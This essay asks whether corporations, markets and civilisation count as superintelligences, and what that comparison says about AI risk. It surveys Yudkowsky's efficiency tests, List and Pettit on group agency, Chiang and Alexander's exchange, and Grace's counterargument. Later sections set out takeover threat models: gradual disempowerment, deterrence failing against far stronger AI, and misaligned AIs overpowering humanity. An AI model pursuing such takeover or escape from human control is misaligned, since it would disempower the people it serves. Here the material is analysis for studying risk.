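Nobody can test whether ten thousand average physicists could have produced general relativity, and the history is ambiguous. Einstein did most of the work himself over about eight years, but he needed a kind of geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s, and his friend Marcel Grossmann had to show it to him. By the end of 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert, who had heard Einstein lecture, was working towards the same equations. Physicists later derived them a second way, from the theory of particles, although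 by then they knew what result they were aiming for. Ten thousand average physicists might therefore have found the theory given a century, so some of the apparent difference in quality between them and Einstein may be a difference in how long they would need.

The example is also stronger evidence that a company isn't superintelligent than that civilisation isn't, because civilisation included Einstein and a company of average physicists doesn't. Even so, one human came up with general relativity, so it can't show that civilisation thinks thoughts that no human could.

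A commenter on AISafety.info's article argued the opposite, saying that people working side by side may never exceed their own level, but that with clever enough organisation their interactions could emulate a greater mind, giving the group depth and perhaps even speed. The commenter is right about depth in principle, because people with pencils and paper can follow any procedure that a computer can. If some program amounts to a mind greater than Einstein's, enough clerks could run it by hand.

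A rough calculation shows how impractical this is. Suppose a brain has 100 trillion connections that each need updating just once a second, and all eight billion people can do one update per second without resting. They would need 10¹⁴ ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours, to reproduce one second of one brain's activity. Einstein's eight years would take them 100,000 years. Someone would first have to write out the procedure, and none of the people following it would need to understand the resulting theory.

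People in real organisations exchange conclusions in words, and somebody has to understand each step before anyone can build on it. Civilisation has advanced a very long way like this, but every step was small enough for a human mind. A price is probably the best candidate for a conclusion that civilisation reaches but none of its members could reach alone.

### Share prices and chess moves

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an uncle who buys shares in Nintendo because he loves its Super Mario games. The people selling him the shares at $14.81 have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had, the first fund to find out would buy shares, pushing up the price until there was no more profit to be made from the discovery. Anyone who spots an error in the price can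 make money by trading on it, and that trading removes the error.

Yudkowsky calls estimates like these epistemically efficient. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, in some domain, if you can't predict which way its errors will go. In symbols, if the true value is X and the agent's estimate is A, then E[X − A], the error you expect given everything you know, is zero. The agent can still be wrong. Even a superintelligence couldn't state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But you would have no reason to expect its estimate to be 10 per cent too low because it overlooked how light hydrogen is, since it can think of that too.

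Instrumental efficiency is the same idea applied to actions. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't find a better way to its goal than the one it chooses. Suppose it pursues a goal U by following plan π₀. If you can name a plan π₁ with a higher expected result, so that E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀], the agent is not instrumentally efficient relative to you.

Chess programs have this property relative to ordinary players. When a strong program makes a move that looks like a blunder, you have probably missed something. Magnus Carlsen is efficient in the same way relative to most people, but not relative to Stockfish, a program that plays better than any human. A slightly stronger opponent is not efficient relative to you, because they usually beat you but still make some mistakes that you correctly recognise.

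The game in which 143,000 people held Carlsen, the world's best player, to a draw shows what a smaller gap looks like. The crowd had five coaches, but on the fifth move, according to TarjeiJS, 35 per cent of it voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and that move lost the vote by only 700. Carlsen later called it a critical moment for the crowd. Seven moves later the crowd played a move he was happy to see until he realised it was good.

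### Where corporations fall short

Yudkowsky's main argument in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* is that corporations have neither kind of efficiency and are therefore not superintelligences.

A large company's judgements are not efficient, even if its share price is. The price often falls straight after the company does something foolish, because investors can see the mistake even if its managers can't. A few firms run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. These might make a firm epistemically efficient in a narrow area if enough people took part and enough money was at stake. Most firms don't use them, and Yudkowsky suspects this is because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

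Companies also choose strategies when people can see better ones. Share prices commonly rise as soon as a company fires a chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had recognised as a mistake for years. The mistake lasted because investors could not profit from recognising it, since the price already reflected the bad management, and they could not change the management by trading. Employees often see better strategies too. Yudkowsky thinks that corporations usually have worse strategic judgement than their smartest employee, and often worse than their own chief executive.

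The underlying reason for all this is that no one knows how to combine people's strategic judgement the way a market combines their forecasts. If corporations were instrumentally efficient, anyone could get the best nuclear reactor a human could imagine by paying a company for it under a well-written contract, but nobody believes this would work.

Yudkowsky leaves out that investors can fix a badly run company by buying enough shares to take control and replace the managers. But takeovers are expensive, so they correct only large errors. He also gives no figures for how often prices jump when an executive leaves. A few cases would be enough for his argument, though, because a company is not efficient relative to investors if they can reliably see even one kind of mistake before the company corrects it.

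### Efficient relative to whom?

According to one reply on the AI Impacts website, corporations are not efficient relative to the smartest other institutions, such as markets, which combine the judgement of many more people, but they might be efficient relative to one person or a small group. If so, history might contain useful cases in which people tried to restrain a future institution that would become efficient relative to them.

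The reply uses Yudkowsky's definitions, which already include the words "relative to you", but rejects his choice of observer. In *Superintelligent* he requires efficiency relative to every human and every human group. Relative to an ordinary airline passenger, Boeing is close to efficient at designing aircraft, so a passenger who thinks the wings are the wrong shape should assume that Boeing has a reason. A better-informed observer has less cause to assume this. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A Boeing employee had asked about the reliance on a single sensor in a 2015 email.

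Yudkowsky's test is hard to apply to civilisation because the observer can be a human group, and civilisation is made of human groups. On almost any subject, some group of specialists will know better than the institutions in charge, so civilisation will always look inefficient to somebody. It fails Bostrom's definition for much the same reason, since that definition measures collectives against the best that exist at the time. The test is informative only if we ask whether one person or a small group can see civilisation's mistakes.

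### Markets, science and the Bank of Japan

In some areas, hardly anyone can improve on civilisation's estimates. *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, describes the short-term relative prices of heavily traded shares as civilisation's best estimates. Firms pay physicists millions of dollars to work on them, provide enormous computing power, and quickly find out whether they were right. Thousands of traders can each correct an error without asking anyone's permission.

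Settled science comes close. Someone who believes they have designed a perpetual motion machine should assume the mistake is their own, as a weak chess player should when the program seems to have blundered. Scientists too gain by exposing one another's errors, and no single person can forbid it. But they gain mainly in reputation, and more slowly, so errors in less active fields can survive for a long time.

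Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating far too little money. A friend asked how he could know this when he was not an economist and Japan also had an ageing population and heavily regulated markets. He replied that he relied on economists with good records, and that nothing in the system would have corrected the bank's mistake. Traders couldn't profit from it because share prices already reflected it. Only the bank could change the money supply, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew.

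In 2013, under a new governor, the Bank of Japan set out to double the money supply. Japan's economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3 per cent, and Yudkowsky treats this as strong support for his view. One period of growth is weak evidence about monetary policy, since economies speed up for many reasons. Nobel laureates had already criticised the bank's policy, and earlier governments had hinted that it should create more money, which is stronger evidence. Informed outsiders at least had good grounds for thinking they saw a better strategy, but they couldn't make the bank follow it.

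Between these extremes are systems whose errors people can see but can't exploit. *What capitalism is good at* (2018) quotes the book's example of the housing market, where some houses are overpriced but nobody can make money by betting that their prices will fall. The book also has a lower standard, "adequacy". Medical treatments vary by orders of magnitude in how much good they do per dollar, but medicine would still be adequate in this sense if nobody had overlooked a well-known way to save ten thousand lives for ten dollars each.

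We can use the medical example to test civilisation's instrumental efficiency. Civilisation has no agreed goal, so we have to supply one, and almost everyone wants fewer people to die of preventable illness. If treatments differ that much in value for money, moving money from the worst to the best would save more lives. Ordinary people can see this, so civilisation fails the test even on a goal that nearly everyone shares.

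Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. In the first, the people who decide are not the people who benefit. In the second, those who know about a problem can't convince those who could act on it. In the third, which he considers the most important, everyone would be better off if they all changed their behaviour, but nobody gains by changing alone. A company can get out of some of these traps because its board can order everyone to change at once, but civilisation has no board. Civilisation contains much better forecasters than any company, but it is worse at acting on what they know.

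### Can its members foresee its moves?

The last test is whether an observer can predict what the agent will do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. If you could predict every move it would make, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself.

An agent is harder still to predict when it knows facts that the observer doesn't. Someone in the eleventh century would understand that running river water over a house could cool it, but wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. Corporations rarely surprise people this much, because humans choose corporate strategies and other humans can usually imagine the options, unless the company's researchers have discovered something that nobody outside knows.

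Civilisation surprises its members much more, at least over long periods. An air conditioner would surprise someone from the eleventh century, but they could learn how it works, so the gap is mostly in knowledge rather than quality of intelligence.

Unpredictability is also poor evidence of intelligence by itself. Yudkowsky notes that a program less competent than we are can still surprise us by searching among unfamiliar options. Deep Blue was impressive because people couldn't predict its moves but could predict that it would probably win. Civilisation shows the same pattern in some technologies. An engineer in 1980 couldn't have designed the computer chips of 2010 but could confidently have predicted that they would be much faster. In politics, however, people often can't predict the outcome any better than the moves, as we would expect when many groups pursue conflicting goals.

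### A verdict that depends on the benchmark

The table compares a corporation, civilisation and a hypothetical AI with one capable, educated person. The AI column mostly follows from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence, so it is not evidence that anyone will build such a machine.

| Test | Large corporation | Civilisation | Hypothetical superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
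| Breadth | Far ahead where work divides | Level with the best person in every field, and far ahead where work divides or accumulates | Far ahead, or perfect, in every field |
| Amount of work | Far ahead | Even further ahead | Far ahead |
| Speed on one problem | No faster, often slower | No faster, often slower | Probably much faster |
| Quality of thought | Level with its best people | Level with the best people, who can build on earlier work | Beyond any human |
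| Epistemic efficiency | Rarely | In heavily traded markets and much settled science | In every field |
| Instrumental efficiency | No, since employees and investors can see better strategies | No, and it has no agreed goal | In every field |
| Moves its members can't foresee | Rarely | In technology, over decades | Usually |

Civilisation has far more breadth than one person and can do far more work, but it is no faster, and it pursues its aims less coherently than a sensible person with a plan. It is not a superintelligence by the strict standard on Arbital. A reader of DeLong's outline suggested dropping the yes-or-no question and asking which problems are still beyond our collective abilities, and when we might become able to solve them.

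It is less clear how much should depend on passing the strict test. A commenter on Arbital granted that corporations are not superintelligences by Bostrom's definition, but thought this had little bearing on why people compare them with AI. The commenter had also seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency. Efficiency in every domain roughly means being smarter in every way, and a system smarter than people in only some ways can already be hard to control. Yudkowsky answered that efficiency separates the most important superintelligences from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to treat as an equal concern. But he also writes in *Superintelligent* that many or most of the problems of aligning AI should appear before a system reaches that level. If so, failing the standard doesn't make a corporation safe, and an AI could fail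 some of the same tests and still be dangerous.

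## Do corporations and markets have goals that conflict with ours?

The danger a corporation poses depends partly on whether its goals conflict with other people's. Tobacco companies promoted cigarettes for decades after their own scientists had linked smoking to cancer, though presumably few of their employees wanted customers to die. We naturally say that the companies wanted something their staff did not, but whether this is literally true depends on what it takes for a group to have goals.

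### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List gives three conditions for being an agent, none of which requires a brain. An agent has beliefs (states that represent how things are) and goals (states that represent how it would like things to be). It can also act on the two together, as someone does when they want tea, believe there is some in the kitchen and go to get it.

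List borrows a test from another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, to tell whether something meets these conditions. We have reason to think a thing is an agent if treating it as one lets us explain and predict what it does better than we could in any other way. Economists predict what firms will do by assuming that they pursue profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. Pedestrians on a street fail the test, and so do workers on strike, who act together but each decide for themselves.

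A corporation is an agent by this test, but a market probably isn't. A market price combines the beliefs of many traders, but we can explain it by what buyers and sellers want, without assuming that the market wants anything. A market can still push people steadily in one direction, much as evolution does.

### How a group can decide what every member rejects

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, shows why a company's goals can't always be just the goals of its members added together. He starts from a puzzle about courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for someone's injury. By law, the defendant is liable only if negligence caused the injury (P) and the defendant had a duty of care towards the victim (Q).

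| | P: negligence caused the injury | Q: there was a duty of care | P and Q: the defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. Judges A and C accept P, and judges B and C accept Q, so each claim has a majority. But only judge C accepts both, so the majority rejects "P and Q".

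Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, because the court can't both be consistent and follow the majority on every question. If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant goes free, as most of them think is right, but the verdict contradicts the majority's view of P and Q. If they vote on P and Q and derive the verdict from the results, the court is consistent but finds the defendant liable, against the opinion of two of its three judges. The court could also clear the defendant and stay consistent, but only by overruling the majority on P or Q.

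Large groups are no less prone to this problem. Suppose 60 per cent of an organisation's members accept P, 60 per cent accept Q, and their opinions on the two are unrelated. Only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent accept both, so the organisation accepts P and Q while 64 per cent of its members reject the combination. A group that never discusses its reasons can also run into the problem over time, because its past decisions on separate issues may settle how it ought to decide a new one.

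Requiring larger majorities would prevent the contradiction. Suppose the group needs more than two-thirds of its members to accept or reject a claim. If it accepts both P and Q, fewer than a third of members reject each one, so fewer than two-thirds reject the combination, too few for the group to reject it. But the three judges split two to one on every question, which isn't more than two-thirds, so their court couldn't decide any of them.

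List and Pettit had already proved that no voting rule avoids the problem altogether. If a rule works for every possible set of consistent opinions, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way by members' opinions on that question alone, it will sometimes give incomplete or inconsistent answers. A group that has to honour its contracts and justify its decisions can hardly do without consistency, so in practice it adopts a procedure that sometimes overrules its members.

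The procedure may even produce a decision that all of them oppose. Pettit imagines three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But if the chair takes a vote on each point, each passes by two votes to one, and the chair who then applies logic will announce that the company accepts the sacrifice.

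This depends on the employees voting honestly. If the one who doubts the protection also pretends to think the danger is slight, the group rejects that point by two votes to one and therefore rejects the sacrifice, as everyone wanted. Critics conclude that members' manoeuvres can explain a group's decisions without a group mind. The dispute continues. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people co-ordinate their intentions.

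The critics seem right about small groups whose members can predict the result. In a company with thousands of staff, different departments settle separate questions, often years apart, so few people could work out which vote to falsify.

Still, the conflict is mild, because most employees accept the company's reasons for the sacrifice, even though none of them favours it. The dilemma doesn't explain how thousands of ordinary people come to sell something that kills their customers. Writers on capitalism explain this by incentives and competition.

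### Chiang's portrait of capitalism

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's story of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this believable because they already know organisations that behave in much the same way. A start-up tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He writes that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine a superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". Quiet Babylon's blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* had made a similar comparison with an imaginary AI that kills everybody so that it can press its own reward button.

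According to Chiang, the strawberry picker lacks insight, the psychological term for recognising one's own condition. He used to find it odd that a machine could solve problems no human could, yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations lack insight too. Their leaders presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and pushes them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

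Chiang thinks technology billionaires' fear of AI is sincere but mistaken. He argues that they expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they would stop at nothing themselves. He rejects the idea that technology companies spread the fear to distract people from what they do with users' data, because Mark Zuckerberg would then have been issuing the loudest warnings, whereas Zuckerberg was rather complacent. Chiang worries instead about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism rather than abandon it.

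### An economy that has to grow

A company that took Chiang's advice might lose out to one that didn't. This problem is central to how Daniel Schmachtenberger, who studies threats to civilisation, and Nate Hagens, who hosts a podcast on energy and the economy, see the world economy. They consider it a superorganism, a word biologists use for an ant colony or beehive that behaves like a single body. Hagens (2020) writes in *Economics for the future* that people organise themselves into companies and nations to maximise financial surplus, which depends on energy, which depends on carbon. The global result is a "mindless, energy hungry, CO2 emitting Superorganism".

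In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) discuss how people without bad intentions might cause harm. One cause is narrow targets. For example, an agency that fights world hunger gets its budget by showing how many people it has fed. It can raise that number with fertilisers and pesticides that ruin soil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. Staff who refuse to do this will miss their target and may lose their jobs, so the agency keeps doing harm that nobody there intended.

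The other cause is competition, which Schmachtenberger illustrates with a thought experiment about the plough. Some early peoples might have refused to castrate, yoke and whip an animal whose spirit they revered. Neighbours who did plough would have had more food, grown more numerous and eventually defeated them. Once a technology gives its users an advantage, everyone else has to adopt it or something comparable, even if most of them would prefer a world without it.

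Hagens adds that money forces the economy to grow, because banks create the money they lend but not the money borrowers need to pay the interest. This argument is weaker, because banks spend much of the interest they receive on wages, dividends and other costs, so borrowers can earn it back without overall growth.

Schmachtenberger has gone further and called corporations, nation-states and the world as a whole "already a general autonomous superintelligence" that serves all their narrow goals together. But those narrow goals don't amount to a single goal. Governments pursue growth because it pays for armies and keeps voters in work, and firms pursue profit, which often produces growth as a by-product. These separate goals explain most of what the world economy does, so by List's test it is probably not an agent. It also doesn't reliably correct itself when growth stops. If Yudkowsky is right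 about the Bank of Japan, the world's third-largest economy stagnated for years because one institution had no reason to fix its mistake.

The superorganism view is therefore more convincing as an account of competition than as a claim about the economy's goals. It also gives no reason to worry less about AI. Hagens compares AI to the turbo button in a video game because he expects it to speed up the extraction and pollution already under way.

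The same impersonal systems do much that people value. Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), named after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, describes markets and state bureaucracies as alien to life in a small community but far better at handling complexity than such communities are. Before these systems existed, you might not have been able to work with someone in a village twenty miles away.

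### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander accepts much of the comparison in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He sees both capitalism and a future AI as optimisers, roughly, things that reliably push towards a particular result, as evolution pushes towards reproductive success. An optimiser needs no beliefs, so a market can be one as well as a company. In Alexander's example, Facebook's employees all know that people value friendships away from a screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligent AI could likewise understand what humans value without caring about it.

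This also helps with Chiang's puzzle about insight. The strawberry picker could step back and ask whether covering the Earth with strawberry fields was a good idea, but if it judged plans only by how many strawberries they produced, it would still approve the plan.

Alexander disagrees with what Chiang infers from the resemblance. Fusion power plants would work much as stars do, but nobody would argue that stars are the real fusion plants and that people will therefore never build one. If anything, the existence of one powerful optimiser that ignores human values makes a second more plausible.

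Alexander is just as critical of the idea that technologists are projecting, or seeing their own faults in something else. A psychiatrist himself, he warns that anyone who looks for such resemblances will find them. He illustrates this with a deliberately absurd argument that physicists invented black holes because star scientists such as Einstein suck money away from the humanities. Chiang's version also gets the history wrong, since Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky developed the worry before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. And even if projection explained why every billionaire believes in the danger, the danger could still be real.

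Some readers commented that Alexander had misread Chiang's essay, which they said was about capitalism and used AI only as a way of looking at it. That is a fair reading of most of the essay. But Chiang also denied that the fears about AI reflect a real threat, and said that we need to worry about Google's dominance and not about DeepMind, its AI research division. Supporting those claims requires evidence about AI.

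### How coherent are a company's goals?

The basic argument for AI risk involves a system that pursues its goals consistently enough to take control of the future. Corporations are much less consistent. Robert Miles accepts that they are more or less agents, but warns against treating a firm's stated goal as its actual one. Economists model both people and firms as trying to make as much money as possible, which fits firms better but simplifies both. A firm's conduct can be better or worse than its stated goal. Chiang argues that Facebook's real goal is to show people advertisements, whatever it says about connecting them with their friends.

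A company also acts only through people who have goals of their own. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (DeLong, 2025) lists principal-agent problems, in which people acting for someone else serve themselves instead, among the risks of new ways of organising. These problems can benefit the public. Arbital gives the example of a company that would gain from assassinating a rival's chief executive. Whoever arranged the murder would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to others. Executives may also turn down profitable plans because they fear personal legal liability, or let a company decline because they are too lazy to compete.

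Voting can make a group's goals inconsistent even when everyone is honest and hard-working. Suppose three directors are choosing between strategies A, B and C. The first ranks them A-B-C, the second B-C-A, and the third C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the company follows the majority and each change of strategy costs a million dollars, it can move from A to C, then to B, then back to A, and have three million dollars less than when it started.

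According to the coherence arguments that Grace describes, waste like this pushes a system towards more consistent goals. Companies remove some inconsistencies, often by giving a chief executive the final decision. But this makes the company's goals more like one person's, so greater coherence doesn't necessarily take them further from human values.

The people inside a company also limit what it will do, and an AI system would have no such people to object. Yudkowsky's standard example of a dangerous AI is a paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. He grants on Arbital that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but points out that they still consist entirely of humans, who might balk at becoming paperclips. Companies rarely act against the personal interests of every director, employee and shareholder,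 though a board could conceivably destroy itself by mistake.

This protects insiders much better than outsiders. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 forum post on historical parallels for AI, describes how European states divided Africa among themselves, imposed borders with little regard for the people living there, and extracted labour and resources for themselves. Those states consisted of humans too, but the people who made the decisions were not the ones who suffered. The protection is also weak against gradual harm, such as climate change, where no single decision looks self-destructive. A company's goals can therefore be very bad for other people even if those goals are incoherent and typically human.

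### Are institutions the real danger?

Corporations and states clearly do serious harm, including some that few of their members want. That doesn't show that they are the real danger and AI is not. Arbital calls this argument "derailing" unless the speaker has already argued that superintelligences are harmless or sufficiently improbable. The harm done by tobacco companies, for example, is almost no evidence for or against either claim.

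Chiang separately argues in his 2017 essay that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could as easily be a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in abstract theorems, as a destroyer of civilisation. One of Alexander's readers replied that if it could equally well take any of a billion forms, we have no grounds for assuming that most of them are safe. Another noted that a machine that cared only about theorems might use our atoms to build a bigger brain. Chiang also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play Go better than any human, used methods that were no help in cooking scrambled eggs. This point is weaker now, because AI systems are far more general than a program that plays one game.

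Chiang has since made a better argument. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang examined the assumptions behind the intelligence explosion and found it less plausible the more closely he looked. He told Time magazine that a computer that makes itself smarter is an interesting idea for a story, but that it is jarring to hear people discuss it as something that will happen (Perrigo, *Ted Chiang*). This argument is better because it addresses whether dangerous AI is likely. But the comparison with corporations adds nothing to it, since it would be just as strong if every corporation were harmless.

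A more modest version of the claim is that institutions deserve our attention first, because they are doing harm now and AI may never do what people fear. This could be true even if AI is dangerous, but defending it requires estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how much extra effort would help, because a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a certain but smaller one.

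We also can't tell from the premise which institutions to fear. Miles observes that people who call corporations misaligned superintelligences then divide mostly along political lines. Some want to control or abolish corporations, while others credit them with most of the wealth of the past two centuries. The physicist Garrett Lisi takes the second side in Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*. He calls corporations sociopaths but considers them a great force for good, and he would welcome machines that ran them. He fears governments far more, because they make their own laws and compete through taxation, violence and war.

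Chiang finds it ironic that people hope to build AI whose goals fit human goals when society has failed to teach corporations any ethics. If the comparison holds, it is a reason to worry more about AI, because companies at least employ people who already understand human values and whom lawmakers can deter with fines and prison sentences. But the failure to control corporations and the failure to align AI have different causes. With tobacco, people knew what to change long before they had the political will to do it, while nobody yet has a reliable method for giving an AI system the goals its makers intend.

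The two dangers may also add to each other. Another of Alexander's readers pointed out that companies that put money first are the most likely to build a powerful AI, so a society that made its companies behave better would have less to fear from the AI they build.

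## If we live safely with corporations and states, is AI less worrying?

Chiang used corporations to explain why technologists fear AI. Grace tests whether that fear makes sense by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the basic argument for AI risk and asking whether we believe the result.

1. Any given corporation will probably have goals, because an organisation that pursues goals is worth more to its owners.
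2. Those goals will probably be disastrous for humans. Nobody has a full description of what people value or a reliable way to instil it in an organisation. A company that cares only about revenue may be useful for years before it has enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense.
3. Corporations with bad goals will be able to take control of the future. They might do it quickly, with some powerful new technology, or slowly, because a corporation is more capable than a person and so keeps gaining money and power.

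By this reasoning, corporations should be on their way to destroying the world. Grace agrees that the argument identifies real problems with corporations, but hardly anyone thinks those problems will end humanity. A few details, such as a point about machine learning, don't apply to corporations, but she doesn't think the argument depends on them. People already live among large, power-seeking systems whose goals they only vaguely understand, and they keep the resulting problems under control, at least "for some definition of 'under control'".

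### What the comparison can show

Philosophers say that an argument "proves too much" if the same reasoning would also prove something false. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because a being that existed only in the mind would not be the greatest we can conceive of. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. His reply suggests that Anselm's argument has a flaw, but it doesn't show where the flaw is or prove that God does not exist. Anselm's defenders can answer by finding a relevant difference between God and islands.

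Grace's comparison works the same way. Either one of the steps is false of corporations, or the argument needs a further premise that is true of AI and false of corporations. She mentions some possible differences. Corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and they may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. But anyone who relies on such a difference has to add it to the argument and show that AI systems will differ in that way. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

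Arbital warns against going further and concluding that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations. It calls this kind of mistake "precedented therefore harmless".

Corporations and AI could also differ in how far their goals are from ours. In the original argument, the AI's goals lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe. Corporate goals are rarely that bad, because a company has to sell things that people want, and Grace grants that these goals overlap with human goals enough for many people to be glad that corporations exist. If so, the second step of the argument doesn't apply to corporations, and they aren't a counterexample to it. Supporters of the argument would then have to show that an AI's goals will be much further from ours than a company's are.

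### The people inside

The most obvious possible reason we can live safely with corporations and states is that they consist of people. Employees may refuse to carry out a terrible plan, and an organisation that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, healthy and reasonably content. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the second effect matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

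They point out that for over a century about 60 per cent of America's GDP went to workers. Consumers, who got most of their money by working, accounted for about 70 per cent of spending, so firms had to please people to make money. States likewise need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight, which has given states reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less, so it can listen to them less.

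People in the security forces can also disobey orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Sometimes one person's judgement is enough to prevent a disaster. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm.

Unlike a corporation or a state, an AI system is not made up of people. In 2026 it still depends on people to make its chips, run the power stations and pay for its services, and they can switch it off. It can also refuse some requests, because developers train it to. But what it refuses depends on how well that training worked, and unlike many of a state's employees, it has no family in the country it might harm.

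AI could also replace the people who work in corporations and states. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and governments to do this, because those that insist on keeping humans in charge will fall behind. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted, and its police robots might never disobey orders. The safety record of corporations would then no longer apply, because it comes from corporations staffed by people.

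*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That may not hold, because AI companies need paying customers and stable supplies of chips and electricity, which a declining society might not provide. But this restraint on AI progress would weaken long before machines had replaced everyone.

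### Too small to threaten everyone

Two AI safety researchers who answered Grace's essay point by point thought the main difference was how powerful each kind of system could become. They argued that people will keep building more capable AI because they will keep wanting harder things done. Some goals, such as preventing all disease, are hard in themselves. Others become harder through competition, such as winning an election when the other side also has an AI to place its advertisements. The researchers expect that people will eventually want something harder to achieve than taking power from humanity, and that a system capable of doing it will also be able to take power.

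Corporations have no obvious way to reach that point. Walmart, the world's largest private employer, has about two million staff, roughly one in every 4,000 people worldwide. Hiring more people brings more conflicting aims and makes the work harder to coordinate. The researchers accept that ordinary economic competition could eventually lead to a terrible outcome, but they expect that to take far longer than it would with advances in AI.

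This explains well why corporations are safe, and it fits the evidence that groups gain less and less from extra members. But the claim that AI will continue past the point where corporations stop is a forecast, and the comparison doesn't support it.

One reader of the reply objected that the ability needed to take over the world keeps rising. People will get better at controlling AI, and may have other AI systems to help them. The reader compared this with the history of weapons. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, armed with swords, crossbows and lances. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than any of them, but can't seize a small city alone, because other people have modern weapons too. Most soldiers don't want to seize power, and those who do need accomplices they can trust. The reader concluded that much depends on whether AI systems would side with one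 another against people.

### Rivals of equal strength

Corporations face plenty of opposition. Arbital lists other companies of the same size, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and the public, all of whom think as fast as the company and are at least as intelligent. If a company behaves badly enough, some of them can stop it.

The same would be true of a misaligned AI if others could credibly punish it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned superintelligence that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. It cooperates as long as the threat of sanctions is believable. Even a stronger AI may hold back if it has a long-term stake in what humans produce, because taking too much now leaves less to take later. An AI with no such stake still can't steal goods that nobody has made yet. Humanity does badly when these protections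 fail together. But this reasoning holds only if the AI wants what humans produce. If machines could do the same work more cheaply, humans' threat to stop working would do little to deter it.

Sanctions also require power. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the objection that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. They answer that peace between states relies on deterrence, which works only between opponents of roughly comparable strength. Humans may not be able to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

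AI systems in 2026 still face this restraint. Several companies have models of similar ability, and none could overpower everyone else. The restraint might not last if one developer's system began improving itself much faster than the others. Arbital describes a scenario in which two projects are only two months apart, but the leader's AI starts to think so fast that those two months become an enormous lead.

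A balance of power among AI systems would help people only if some of the systems were on their side. Cappelen and colleagues consider a future population in which some AIs are aligned and others are not. If the two sides bargained, the aligned AIs could secure a share of the world's resources for humanity. But the two sides might fight instead, or the misaligned AIs might be able to easily destroy humanity despite the opposition. The aligned AIs might also be weaker, because making a system safe could make it less capable.

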